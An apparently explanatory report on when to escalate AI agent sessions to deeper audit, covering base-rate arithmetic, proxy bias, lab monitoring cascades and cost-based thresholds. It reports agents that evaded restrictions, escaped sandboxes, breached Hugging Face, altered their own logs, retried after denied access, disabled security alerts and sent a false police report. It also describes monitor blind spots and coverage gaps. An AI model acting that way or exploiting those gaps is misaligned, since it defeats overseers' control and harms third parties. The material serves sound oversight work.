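# When to escalate AI agent activity to deeper audit: thresholds, anomaly detection, human judgement and proxy-based flags

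## What an escalation trigger does, and why rare events make it hard

An escalation trigger is a rule for selecting the small part of an organisation's AI agent activity that deserves a closer look. Organisations that run many agents record what they do, but nobody can read all the records. Software therefore runs a cheap check on every record and sends a few to a person or another AI model for slower, more expensive review. The trigger has to select few enough records that false alarms don't overwhelm the reviewers, but enough that they still see the ones that matter. Computer network security specialists have worked on the same problem since about 1980, and much of the vocabulary and the central calculation come from their work.

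### From a session to an audit

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. This working definition comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a request to use a tool (a "tool call"). The tool's output then joins the conversation, and the next step begins.

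A session is one run of an agent on a task, including everything the agent read, reasoned and did. Research papers often call this a "trajectory". Sessions are long. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A typical session had about four exchanges with the user, and each prompt led to around ten actions (sometimes over a hundred) and 2,400 words of output. That makes roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words per session, not counting the files the agent read.

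Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it cannot reliably link the separate requests from agents its customers have built. It sees those agents' tool calls only individually, and a call can look harmless even when the full sequence would not.

Escalation starts with signals, meaning anything in the session that bears on whether it is suspicious. A monitor (a rule, a statistical model or an AI model) turns them into a score that rises with how strongly the session seems to need an audit. Pramod and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and average several scores from the same monitor. If the score reaches a threshold, the session gets a flag, which sends it to the next, closer stage of review. The last stage is deeper audit, a resource-intensive examination by a person or an investigating model that ends in a finding.

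Take an agent that pays invoices for a small firm. One evening it changes a supplier's bank details and an hour later pays the supplier. A monitor that looks for this sequence gives the session a 7, the threshold stands at 6, and the session gets a flag. An auditor opens it, rings the supplier, hears that the new account is genuine and closes the case. The flag was never a finding of wrongdoing. It was a decision to spend an auditor's time. (The large AI laboratories put several monitors between the session and the auditor, but the logic is the same.)

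### Why nobody audits everything

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, 50 of which warrant deeper audit, and its reviewers can audit 200 a day. These figures are invented, and a real company would not know how many sessions warrant deeper audit.

At the session length Anthropic measured, the day's output is nearly a billion words. At 250 words a minute, one session takes almost 40 minutes to read, so the company would need some 8,000 people reading for eight hours a day. Software reads faster, but running it also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank to argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much to be practical. They also report that classifiers checking a model's output in real time can add over 20% to the cost of running it, an overhead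 that Anthropic later cut to about 1% by using the expensive analysis only on the small share that a light check flags.

Someone still has to judge whatever the software flags. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity in large software organisations was scarce even before agents began producing work for review, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Checking code quality differs from auditing an agent's conduct, but both depend on the same limited supply of attentive experts.

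Delay is a separate problem. A company could make a person approve each action before it happens, but Anthropic points out that this becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In its data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Most of the waiting would also be unnecessary, since only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible by the estimate of Anthropic's own model. But those few are the actions for which a late review matters. As Pramod and colleagues note, nobody can get leaked data back, and an audit the next morning can establish what happened but can't undo it.

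User privacy is also a reason not to audit everything, even for a company with unlimited money and staff. Jarmak warns that an agent's working record may contain passwords, business secrets and personal information, and every audit shows that record to someone the user didn't choose to share it with. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic relied on classifications made by its own model because privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

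### The arithmetic of rare events

The base rate is the share of all sessions that warrant deeper audit. In the example it is 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%. If reviewers picked the sessions for their 200 audits at random, they would find one that warranted deeper audit about every ten days.

How much a trigger improves on chance depends on two rates. The detection rate is the share of sessions warranting audit that get a flag. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that get one. Reviewers, however, experience neither of these directly. What they notice is precision, the share of flagged sessions that really warranted an audit. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

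precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here are two possible triggers for the company.

| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True flags a day | 40 | 30 |
| False flags a day | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | about 4% | about 23% |

Suppose 50 of 100,000 sessions are harmful. Even a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless sessions would produce about 40 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

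The strict trigger is much better for this company, even though it misses ten more of the sessions that matter. It raises 130 flags, so reviewers can check them all within their 200 audits and reach all 30 true ones. The sensitive trigger raises about 1,040 flags, and reviewers who audited 200 of them at random would find about eight true ones. They could start with the highest scores, but that amounts to raising the threshold, and there are formulas for how far to raise it.

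Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of sessions. Test results can hide it too because, as Pramod and colleagues remark, misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark designed to study it. They avoid measures that shift with the share of harmful cases, and they report the detection rate at a false alarm rate below 10%. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but in the example a 10% false alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false flags a day, fifty times what the reviewers can handle. A deployer therefore needs results at much lower false alarm rates.

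The classic statement of the problem comes from a computer security paper, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

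Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, which he groups into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. If detection drops to 70%, that share falls only to about 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in a thousand, the system raises 100 false alarms a day, and only around 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

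Axelsson's mathematics is not in dispute, but his claim about human patience has weaker support. He expected that if few alarms were true, the security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even with time to investigate each one. He based this on research on operators in power stations, mills and ships, and he says nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection. His frequencies were also assumptions. In published test results, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed. Detectors that flagged unusual behaviour did worst, though only one study of them was strong enough to use. Some detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to the required level.

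The sessions the company in the example is looking for are easier to detect reliably than the intrusions at Axelsson's installation because they are 25 times as common. The company would lose that advantage if its monitor flagged single actions instead of whole sessions, and only one action in each of the 50 sessions revealed the problem. At 40 actions a session, the monitor would be looking for 50 actions in 4 million, and the strict trigger's false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 4,000 false flags a day. Axelsson also recognized this difficulty and left the choice of unit as an open problem.

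A deployer cannot solve the problem of false alarms by ignoring weak ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later journal article, points out that acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

### Unusual, unauthorised, harmful

A flag can reflect a suspicion that the activity is unusual, unauthorised or harmful. So far, "warrants deeper audit" has covered all three without distinguishing them.

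Intrusion detection research has confused them from the start. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), an earlier version of the same paper, quotes a 1980 report by James P. Anderson on catching people who use someone else's account. Anderson proposed looking for use at odd hours, abnormally frequent use and abnormal volumes of data. This is reasonable for a stolen account, since a thief's habits probably differ from the owner's, but unusual use is only a clue that the person lacks permission.

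Whether an agent's action is unusual often doesn't show whether it is unauthorised or harmful. The invoice agent's change of bank details was unusual, but it was authorised and did no harm. If the agents in some department have always opened a payroll folder that nobody gave them permission to read, their access is unauthorised but normal, so a comparison with past activity will not flag it. If a landlord tells an agent to turn down applicants with foreign-sounding surnames, and the agent does so every week, the work is routine and has the user's full permission, but it is still harmful.

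Each suspicion also requires different evidence. To judge whether a session is unusual, a monitor needs a history of ordinary sessions. Whether it is unauthorised depends on what the agent had permission to do and what the user asked for. Whether it was harmful depends on what happened to people afterwards, which may not appear in the session.

The invoice case was a false alarm if the company wants to find harmful sessions, but a correct flag if it wants every odd payment checked. Redefining what a monitor is for can therefore double or halve its precision, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

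### Whose traits are at stake

A protected trait is a personal characteristic, such as ethnicity, religion, sex, disability or national origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. An AI agent has no protected traits in law, but the people it acts for do, as do the people it deals with on their behalf.

Those people bear the consequences of a flag. While the auditor looks into the invoice agent, payment to the supplier may be delayed. The audit also exposes the firm's correspondence to a stranger. If the company suspends the account as a precaution, the firm loses a tool it may need that day. Because precision is low, most of this harm falls on people whose agents did nothing to warrant it, about 1,000 sessions a day under the sensitive trigger. This is a small nuisance if it is spread evenly over all users, but if it falls repeatedly on users of one national origin, they bear the burden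 of a search that mostly concerns other people.

This can happen through a proxy even if the monitor has no access to anyone's ethnicity or religion. A proxy is a feature that is not a protected trait but correlates with one and can stand in for it in a decision. A postcode, for example, can stand in for ethnicity in a city where ethnic groups live in different districts.

Agent sessions contain many details that could act as proxies for protected traits. Anthropic's study of Claude Code used a model to infer each user's occupation from clues such as file names, referenced documents and vocabulary, and this worked in about 70% of sessions. Occupation is not a protected trait in the sense used here, but names, languages and addresses in the same files could plausibly reveal traits that are. A monitor that reads whole sessions also reads these details, and they can affect its scores.

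Bias can come from the agent or from the flag, and both can occur in one session. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents take on new clients, where a reviewer of a flagged case has to determine whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. If it was discriminatory, the client was wronged, and the flag may help reveal it. But when the flag itself is based on a proxy, the monitoring is what causes the wrong, and the reviewer has little chance of noticing because they see only one session at a time.

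## How AI laboratories route agent activity to closer review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run large numbers of agents internally to write code, do research and take tests. In 2026, all three published accounts of how they monitor these agents. The accounts describe escalation triggers used on real traffic, though the companies chose what to include.

### What a monitor can look at

The simplest signal is a single action, such as a request that a firewall blocked, the use of a password or access key, or a connection to an unfamiliar internet address. The Indian Express describes a basic monitor from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI system checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. If the action looks harmful, the system pauses the run and sends the case to a person. METR also found that this can fail if the action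 falls outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor or looks harmless to it, or if a person clears the action by mistake.

Some problems only become visible over a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long stretches. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's own instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions and published them on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. A monitor can only see that persistence if it has the whole session. The same is true of growing scope. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University in Australia, told The Indian Express that an agent can pick up tools and access little by little until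 it does far more than anyone approved, without any single dramatic moment.

Many agents also write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act, which can reveal a purpose that the action doesn't. An agent that deletes a log file may be tidying up or removing evidence, and the command is the same either way. But reasoning can also mislead a monitor. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language comparison of the three companies, METR studied an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, probably because the reasoning made the actions sound justified. This was one incident, and a monitor that can't read the reasoning might also flag many more harmless sessions, but the result suggests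 that an extra signal can make a score worse.

As a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise patterns in those numbers, such as the pattern that Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) links to cheating. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already done most of it.

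All of these signals come from the agent or its session, and an agent may be able to alter the session's record. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Indian Express reports that about a fifth of those agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions. Network logs help because other machines write them, so reviewers can use them to check the session's record.

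The last kind of signal is a pattern across agents. Roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and Arora says none of them looked suspicious individually. A monitor that scored each session separately could have given them all low scores. If agents from two companies work together, neither company has the full record.

### Denied, then tried another way

Since 23 September 2026, OpenAI has disclosed several incidents in which its agents gained unauthorised access to government websites, including that of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Arora writes in The Indian Express that the agent in the Medicare case was asked to compile publicly available data on medical spending. He thinks the combination of events that followed ("was denied access, then tried a different way again") should have set off an alarm.

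A refusal or a search for another source means little on its own. Agents routinely run into refusals because links expire, passwords lapse and websites block automated visitors, and a good research assistant looks for a second source when the first one fails. A refusal followed by a search for another source means more, because the agent had notice of a limit and carried on anyway.

Flagging a sequence of events can be much more precise than flagging any single event in it. Suppose that at the company with 100,000 sessions a day, 5,000 harmless sessions contain a refusal, 20,000 contain a switch to a second source, and 200 contain a refusal followed by another attempt to reach the same data. Suppose also that 30 of the 50 sessions that warrant an audit contain this sequence. Flagging every refusal would give a precision of about 0.6%, and flagging every switch would give about 0.15%. Flagging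 only the sequence would give 13% and raise 230 flags a day, slightly more than the reviewers can audit.

To interpret the sequence, a monitor still has to distinguish a technical fault from a deliberate block and check whether the agent was allowed to use the second route. A page that fails to load is not a refusal, and an office that blocks automated downloads from its main site may offer the same table on an open-data page that any agent may use. Arora makes the related point that when companies never specify what their agents may do, their monitors end up comparing the agents' conduct with a vague idea of good behaviour. His account of the Medicare case is a comment to a newspaper, not a technical record, so it supports the reasoning behind the signal but doesn't show how often monitors miss it.

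### Pausing the session and asking the user

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions only after they had ended. A model called GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' reasoning and tool use, then sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

Review was too slow for a persistent OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and, before restoring limited access, added a monitor that follows the whole session as it happens. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can tell the agent to continue if the alarm was false.

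The user is often the best person to ask. In the invoice example, the firm's owner might have known at once that the supplier had changed banks, and no auditor would have had to ring anyone. But asking the user only works when the agent has done something the user didn't want. The landlord who ordered an agent to reject applicants with foreign-sounding surnames would let it continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts and notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a rerun. The severity label deserves some caution, because in one of the "low-severity" cases the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its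 machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less often without weakening it. A needless pause can hold up hours of work, and a user who sees many of them may start to press "continue" without looking. OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor paused sessions before or after the tuning, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made it miss more cases.

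### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a post of 29 October, describes a larger system with four layers of software followed by human reviewers. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deceiving users, acting without permission or manipulating a test. The system is a cascade, in which a monitor that is cheap to run screens a large volume of activity and more expensive monitors check only what it passes on. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) and a news report by the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit both describe the system in detail.

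Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to miss as little as possible, even though this produces false alarms. Everything they flag goes to Layer 1. So does a random 5% of what they don't flag, because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the company with 100,000 sessions a day, a sample like this could contain almost 5,000, about 25 times what the reviewers can audit, so random checks on that scale are only possible if software reads the sessions.

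Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1, a more expensive monitor. One is internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the other is frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding them for success at tasks. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the sensitivity of the probes but doesn't elaborate.

Layer 1 is an AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. For frontier training and Codex, it runs at the end of every turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checking this traffic at least every 30 minutes, because a single turn can last much longer.

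METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, tested the version of the monitor that OpenAI used until 21 July, before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found and is still working on one.

When the Layer 1 model flags a case, the case goes to an investigating agent in Layer 2, which can read the suspected agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases where someone may need to step in, such as an agent that has escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). The alignment investigator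 looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate danger. A single suspicion score wouldn't capture the fact that a session can matter a great deal to one investigator and very little to the other.

Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads, including Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's record with evidence from outside the session, such as network logs, other system data and information from past incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers compare reports from different cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. For workloads without Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can still alert people directly.

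For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model has tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of the other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

### When an alert reaches a person

High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where the company has switched paging on. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every workload.

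| Workload | Layer 0 (probes) | Layer 3 (outside evidence) | Paging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Skipped | Yes | At any hour |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Office hours |
| Internal Codex use | Skipped | Yes | Off |
| Workloads without Layer 3 | Yes | No | Office hours |

Codex is the exception. Its traffic goes straight to a model-based reviewer and suspicious cases can pass through every later layer, but OpenAI has turned off the page that would go out at the end. High volume may be part of the reason. If employees use the agent all day, even a low false alarm rate produces a steady stream of pages, and Axelsson expected people to ignore a system like that.

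Some critical alerts can automatically pause the affected workload while the investigation continues. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Currently, if nobody responds, the agent keeps running unless one of the existing automatic pauses applies.

When a training sample triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, because a model that loses reward for revealing misconduct may learn to hide it. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says it still tracks these flags over the course of training and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause the run. A flag can therefore be useful as part of a count even if nobody audits that session.

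### The replay and the September alert

The Hugging Face breach began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran without misalignment monitors. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the same times.

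OpenAI produced this reconstruction itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI had also expanded the system because of this incident, so the designers already knew what the monitors would encounter.

The paging schedule raises another doubt, because the breach began in an evaluation and evaluations only page people during office hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, about twice the 30-hour margin in the replay. An automatic pause could make up for that delay, but the published accounts don't establish that one would have been triggered.

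The second result comes from a live event in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. This is better evidence than a replay because nobody had prepared the case, but it is OpenAI's own account of a single success. It also came from the only workload whose alerts can page people at any hour.

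OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol did better partly because the monitoring instructions were written with it in mind.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates monitoring after the event from measures that block an action. According to Diario TI's summary of the monitoring as of 15 July, an automated system read transcripts of internal use afterwards, using models weaker than the ones it was checking, and a separate monitor searched training data for signs that a model had cheated to earn rewards. Anthropic says its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but it doesn't publish percentages.

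The system checked only a 0.2% sample of the traffic in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the company with 100,000 sessions a day, a 0.2% sample would be 200 sessions, so even a perfect monitor would find no more than reviewers who picked their audits at random. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

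Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives Anthropic's figures for August. About 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor, which checks each action before it takes effect, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A separate system that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged one or two in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

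At that rate, the company in the example would get 100 to 200 flags a day, which its reviewers could just about handle. We can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether those flags would include many of the 50 sessions that warrant an audit, because the figures cover the number of flags and escalations but not what reviewers found.

Human review at Anthropic is also slow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August Risk Report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Diario TI reports that the reviewers found areas with reduced coverage and human review that lagged by days. They concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. They worked only from the Risk Report, so they didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing,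 and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Detection can take weeks. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, describes a false report that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. It isn't clear whether monitoring missed the report or flagged it and nobody read the flag until then.

Google DeepMind's 18 June plan treats agents as potential insider threats, like employees who could abuse their legitimate access. It proposes measuring a monitoring system by its coverage, ability to detect problems and response time. A prototype has reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact, and DeepMind based a live monitor of an agent called Gemini Spark on it. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system and no details of which measures the company has put into operation.

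DeepMind says that most of the events its prototype flagged reflected misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile intent. OpenAI describes a similar misunderstanding, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on whether the company is looking for hostile agents or for unauthorised actions.

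### Why customers' agents follow a different route

OpenAI also uses a version of this system to monitor some external use, when customers use tools with models that exceed the critical cybersecurity threshold in its risk framework. This version can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent automatically to their security teams. Unlike the internal system, it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers.

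NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI adapted the system to technical limitations and privacy requirements. When OpenAI reviews internal use, its reviewers read their own company's records, but a customer's session may contain other people's contracts, medical letters or payroll files. OpenAI has also promised some customers that it won't retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context and an investigator with little to examine. The system monitors tool use through OpenAI's Responses API but not through its Chat Completions API.

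Sending the flag to the customer protects privacy and puts the question to someone who probably knows what the agent was allowed to do. But it has the same weakness as asking the user in the July system. A business that wants an agent to do something harmful will itself receive the warning, and nobody at OpenAI routinely reviews the case.

### What the laboratories leave out

OpenAI's July and December posts don't give the score at which a monitor flags a session, the precision of its flags, or its error rates for different groups of users. Neither do the descriptions of the three companies' systems in Diario TI, NDTV Profit and Business Today. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI's October post gives no numerical detection rates. OpenAI has therefore published something about coverage and response time, two of the three things DeepMind proposes to measure, but no figure for the third, detection.

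Companies may have good reasons to keep exact thresholds secret, since knowing them could help someone avoid review. Not reporting precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be serious, is harder to excuse. Anthropic's reviewers handle about 50 high-priority cases a week, so the company could count how many are serious.

Detection rates are difficult to measure even internally, because nobody has a list of what the monitors missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases its March system missed in real traffic. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, but examples can't show what share of such behaviour the monitors catch.

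In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test specific claims, including that its monitors cover all internal deployment and would detect agents running without the company's authorisation. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

Overall coverage and detection rates would still not show whether false flags fall more heavily on some groups of users. A laboratory's internal monitoring covers its employees, but external monitoring affects the public. Reading flags side by side is one way to notice that they cluster on users with, say, foreign names, but OpenAI's staff don't routinely do this with external flags because they go to separate customers. Software could count flags by group without anyone reading the sessions, if OpenAI had the necessary data, but none of the accounts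 mentions such a count.

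## How to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a company's audits cost and what they save, so OpenAI's thresholds would be of little use to a smaller company even if OpenAI published them. The smaller company can calculate its own threshold from those two amounts if it can convert the monitor's scores into probabilities.

### What an audit costs and what it saves

Let *p* be the probability that a session warrants deeper audit, *c* the cost of an audit, and *L* the loss that an audit prevents if the session does warrant one. On average, auditing the session saves *pL* and costs *c*. The audit pays for itself when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

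*p* > *c* / *L*.

If an audit takes an hour of an auditor's time at $60 an hour and would prevent a $30,000 loss when a session is harmful, the threshold for auditing is a probability of harm of 60 / 30,000, or 0.2%. A session that is 99.7% likely to be harmless is therefore still worth auditing.

The general principle, from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. An audit costs 60 dollars whatever the auditor finds. Leaving the session alone costs nothing if it is harmless and 30,000 dollars if it isn't, so the expected cost is also 60 dollars when the probability of harm is 0.2%.

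In the formula, *L* is the loss an audit can prevent, which may be much less than the damage the session causes. If a leaked customer file does 100,000 dollars of damage and an audit the next morning can reduce that by 30%, *L* is 30,000 dollars. The cost of the audit, *c*, should also include costs it imposes on other people. If holding up a supplier's payment costs the user 40 dollars, *c* rises to 100 dollars and the threshold to 0.33%.

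In the running example, the strict trigger raises 130 flags a day and finds 30 of the 50 sessions that warrant an audit, while the sensitive one raises 1,040 and finds 40. Moving from strict to sensitive would add 910 audits a day, which would cost 54,600 dollars and prevent another 300,000 dollars of losses. The strict trigger is better only because the reviewers can't do more than 200 audits, so at these prices the company should hire more reviewers.

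### Turning scores into probabilities

Applying the cost rule requires a probability, but a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean 70%. A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 0.2% of the sessions it rates at 0.2% warrant an audit. If the true share is 0.02%, the company spends 60 dollars per audit to prevent an average loss of 6 dollars. If the true share is 2%, the company doesn't audit sessions just below the threshold, even though their expected loss is about 600 dollars each.

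Training data is a common source of poor calibration. Developers often train monitors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a realistic set would contain almost no harmful ones. The resulting probabilities assume that half of all sessions warrant an audit. To correct them, the company can convert each probability to odds and multiply by the real odds that a session warrants an audit, which in the running example are 50 to 99,950, or about 1 to 2,000. A rating of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 2,000, or a probability of about 0.2%. A session that this monitor rates at 80% is therefore only just worth an audit. Developers can also make the correction during training by changing the share of harmless examples, and Elkan proves a theorem about how to do this.

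Calibration is hard to check near the threshold. If reviewers audited 200 sessions that the monitor had rated at 0.2%, they would expect 0.4 cases, so they would learn almost nothing from finding none. They would need thousands of audits at that level. A company can get reasonable estimates for high scores, where audits often find something, and fit a rising curve through the results, but the lower end of the curve will be partly guesswork.

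### Rules that need no probabilities

A company without usable probabilities can choose a false alarm rate instead. For a rate of 0.1%, it scores 10,000 harmless sessions and sets the threshold at the score that only ten of them exceed. This doesn't require any harmful examples or an estimate of losses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several of Anthropic's classifiers this way, so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

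Fixing the false alarm rate doesn't ensure that the monitor detects much. A monitor that flagged 0.1% of sessions at random would have a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but it would catch only about one in a thousand of the sessions that need an audit. The reviewers' workload would also grow with traffic. If the company went from 100,000 sessions a day to a million, false flags would rise from 100 a day to 1,000, and the reviewers could no longer keep up.

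Fixing a rate also requires scores spread out enough for the threshold to separate them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless messages. One monitor gave so many scores near the maximum of 1 that its threshold had to be within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then determined some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests got a different verdict when the same monitor ran again.

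The other simple rule is to audit the highest scores until the reviewers run out of time, which in the example means the top 200 every day. The workload always matches the reviewers' capacity, and the scores only have to rank sessions correctly. But reviewers will audit 200 sessions on a quiet day even if the last 150 are hardly worth opening, and they will stop at 200 on a bad day, when they most need to continue. An incident involving 700 agents, like the Hugging Face breach, would fill the queue for three and a half days.

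A capacity rule also makes the threshold depend on other people's sessions. The same invoice job might get an audit on a Sunday, when few agents are working, but not on a Monday. Because the queue is always exactly full, managers can't tell from its length that they have too few reviewers. The company can measure the shortfall by also calculating the cost threshold and counting the sessions that exceed it but don't get an audit.

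### Severity tiers and hard rules

A single threshold treats every missed case as equally serious. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan (2001) points out that in many applications the seriousness of an error varies from case to case, as the probability does, so a system has to estimate both.

Anthropic's 0-to-10 harm scale could serve for the cost side. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how Anthropic used the scale to study Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged. The examples below come from that scale, but the dollar amounts are invented.

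| Harm | Grade | Loss an audit prevents | Threshold at 60 dollars an audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwriting a scratch file | 0 | 50 dollars | None, since an audit costs more than the loss |
| Deleting rows from a live database | 7 | 30,000 dollars | 0.2% |
| Leaking the company's entire source code | 10 | 3 million dollars | 0.002% |

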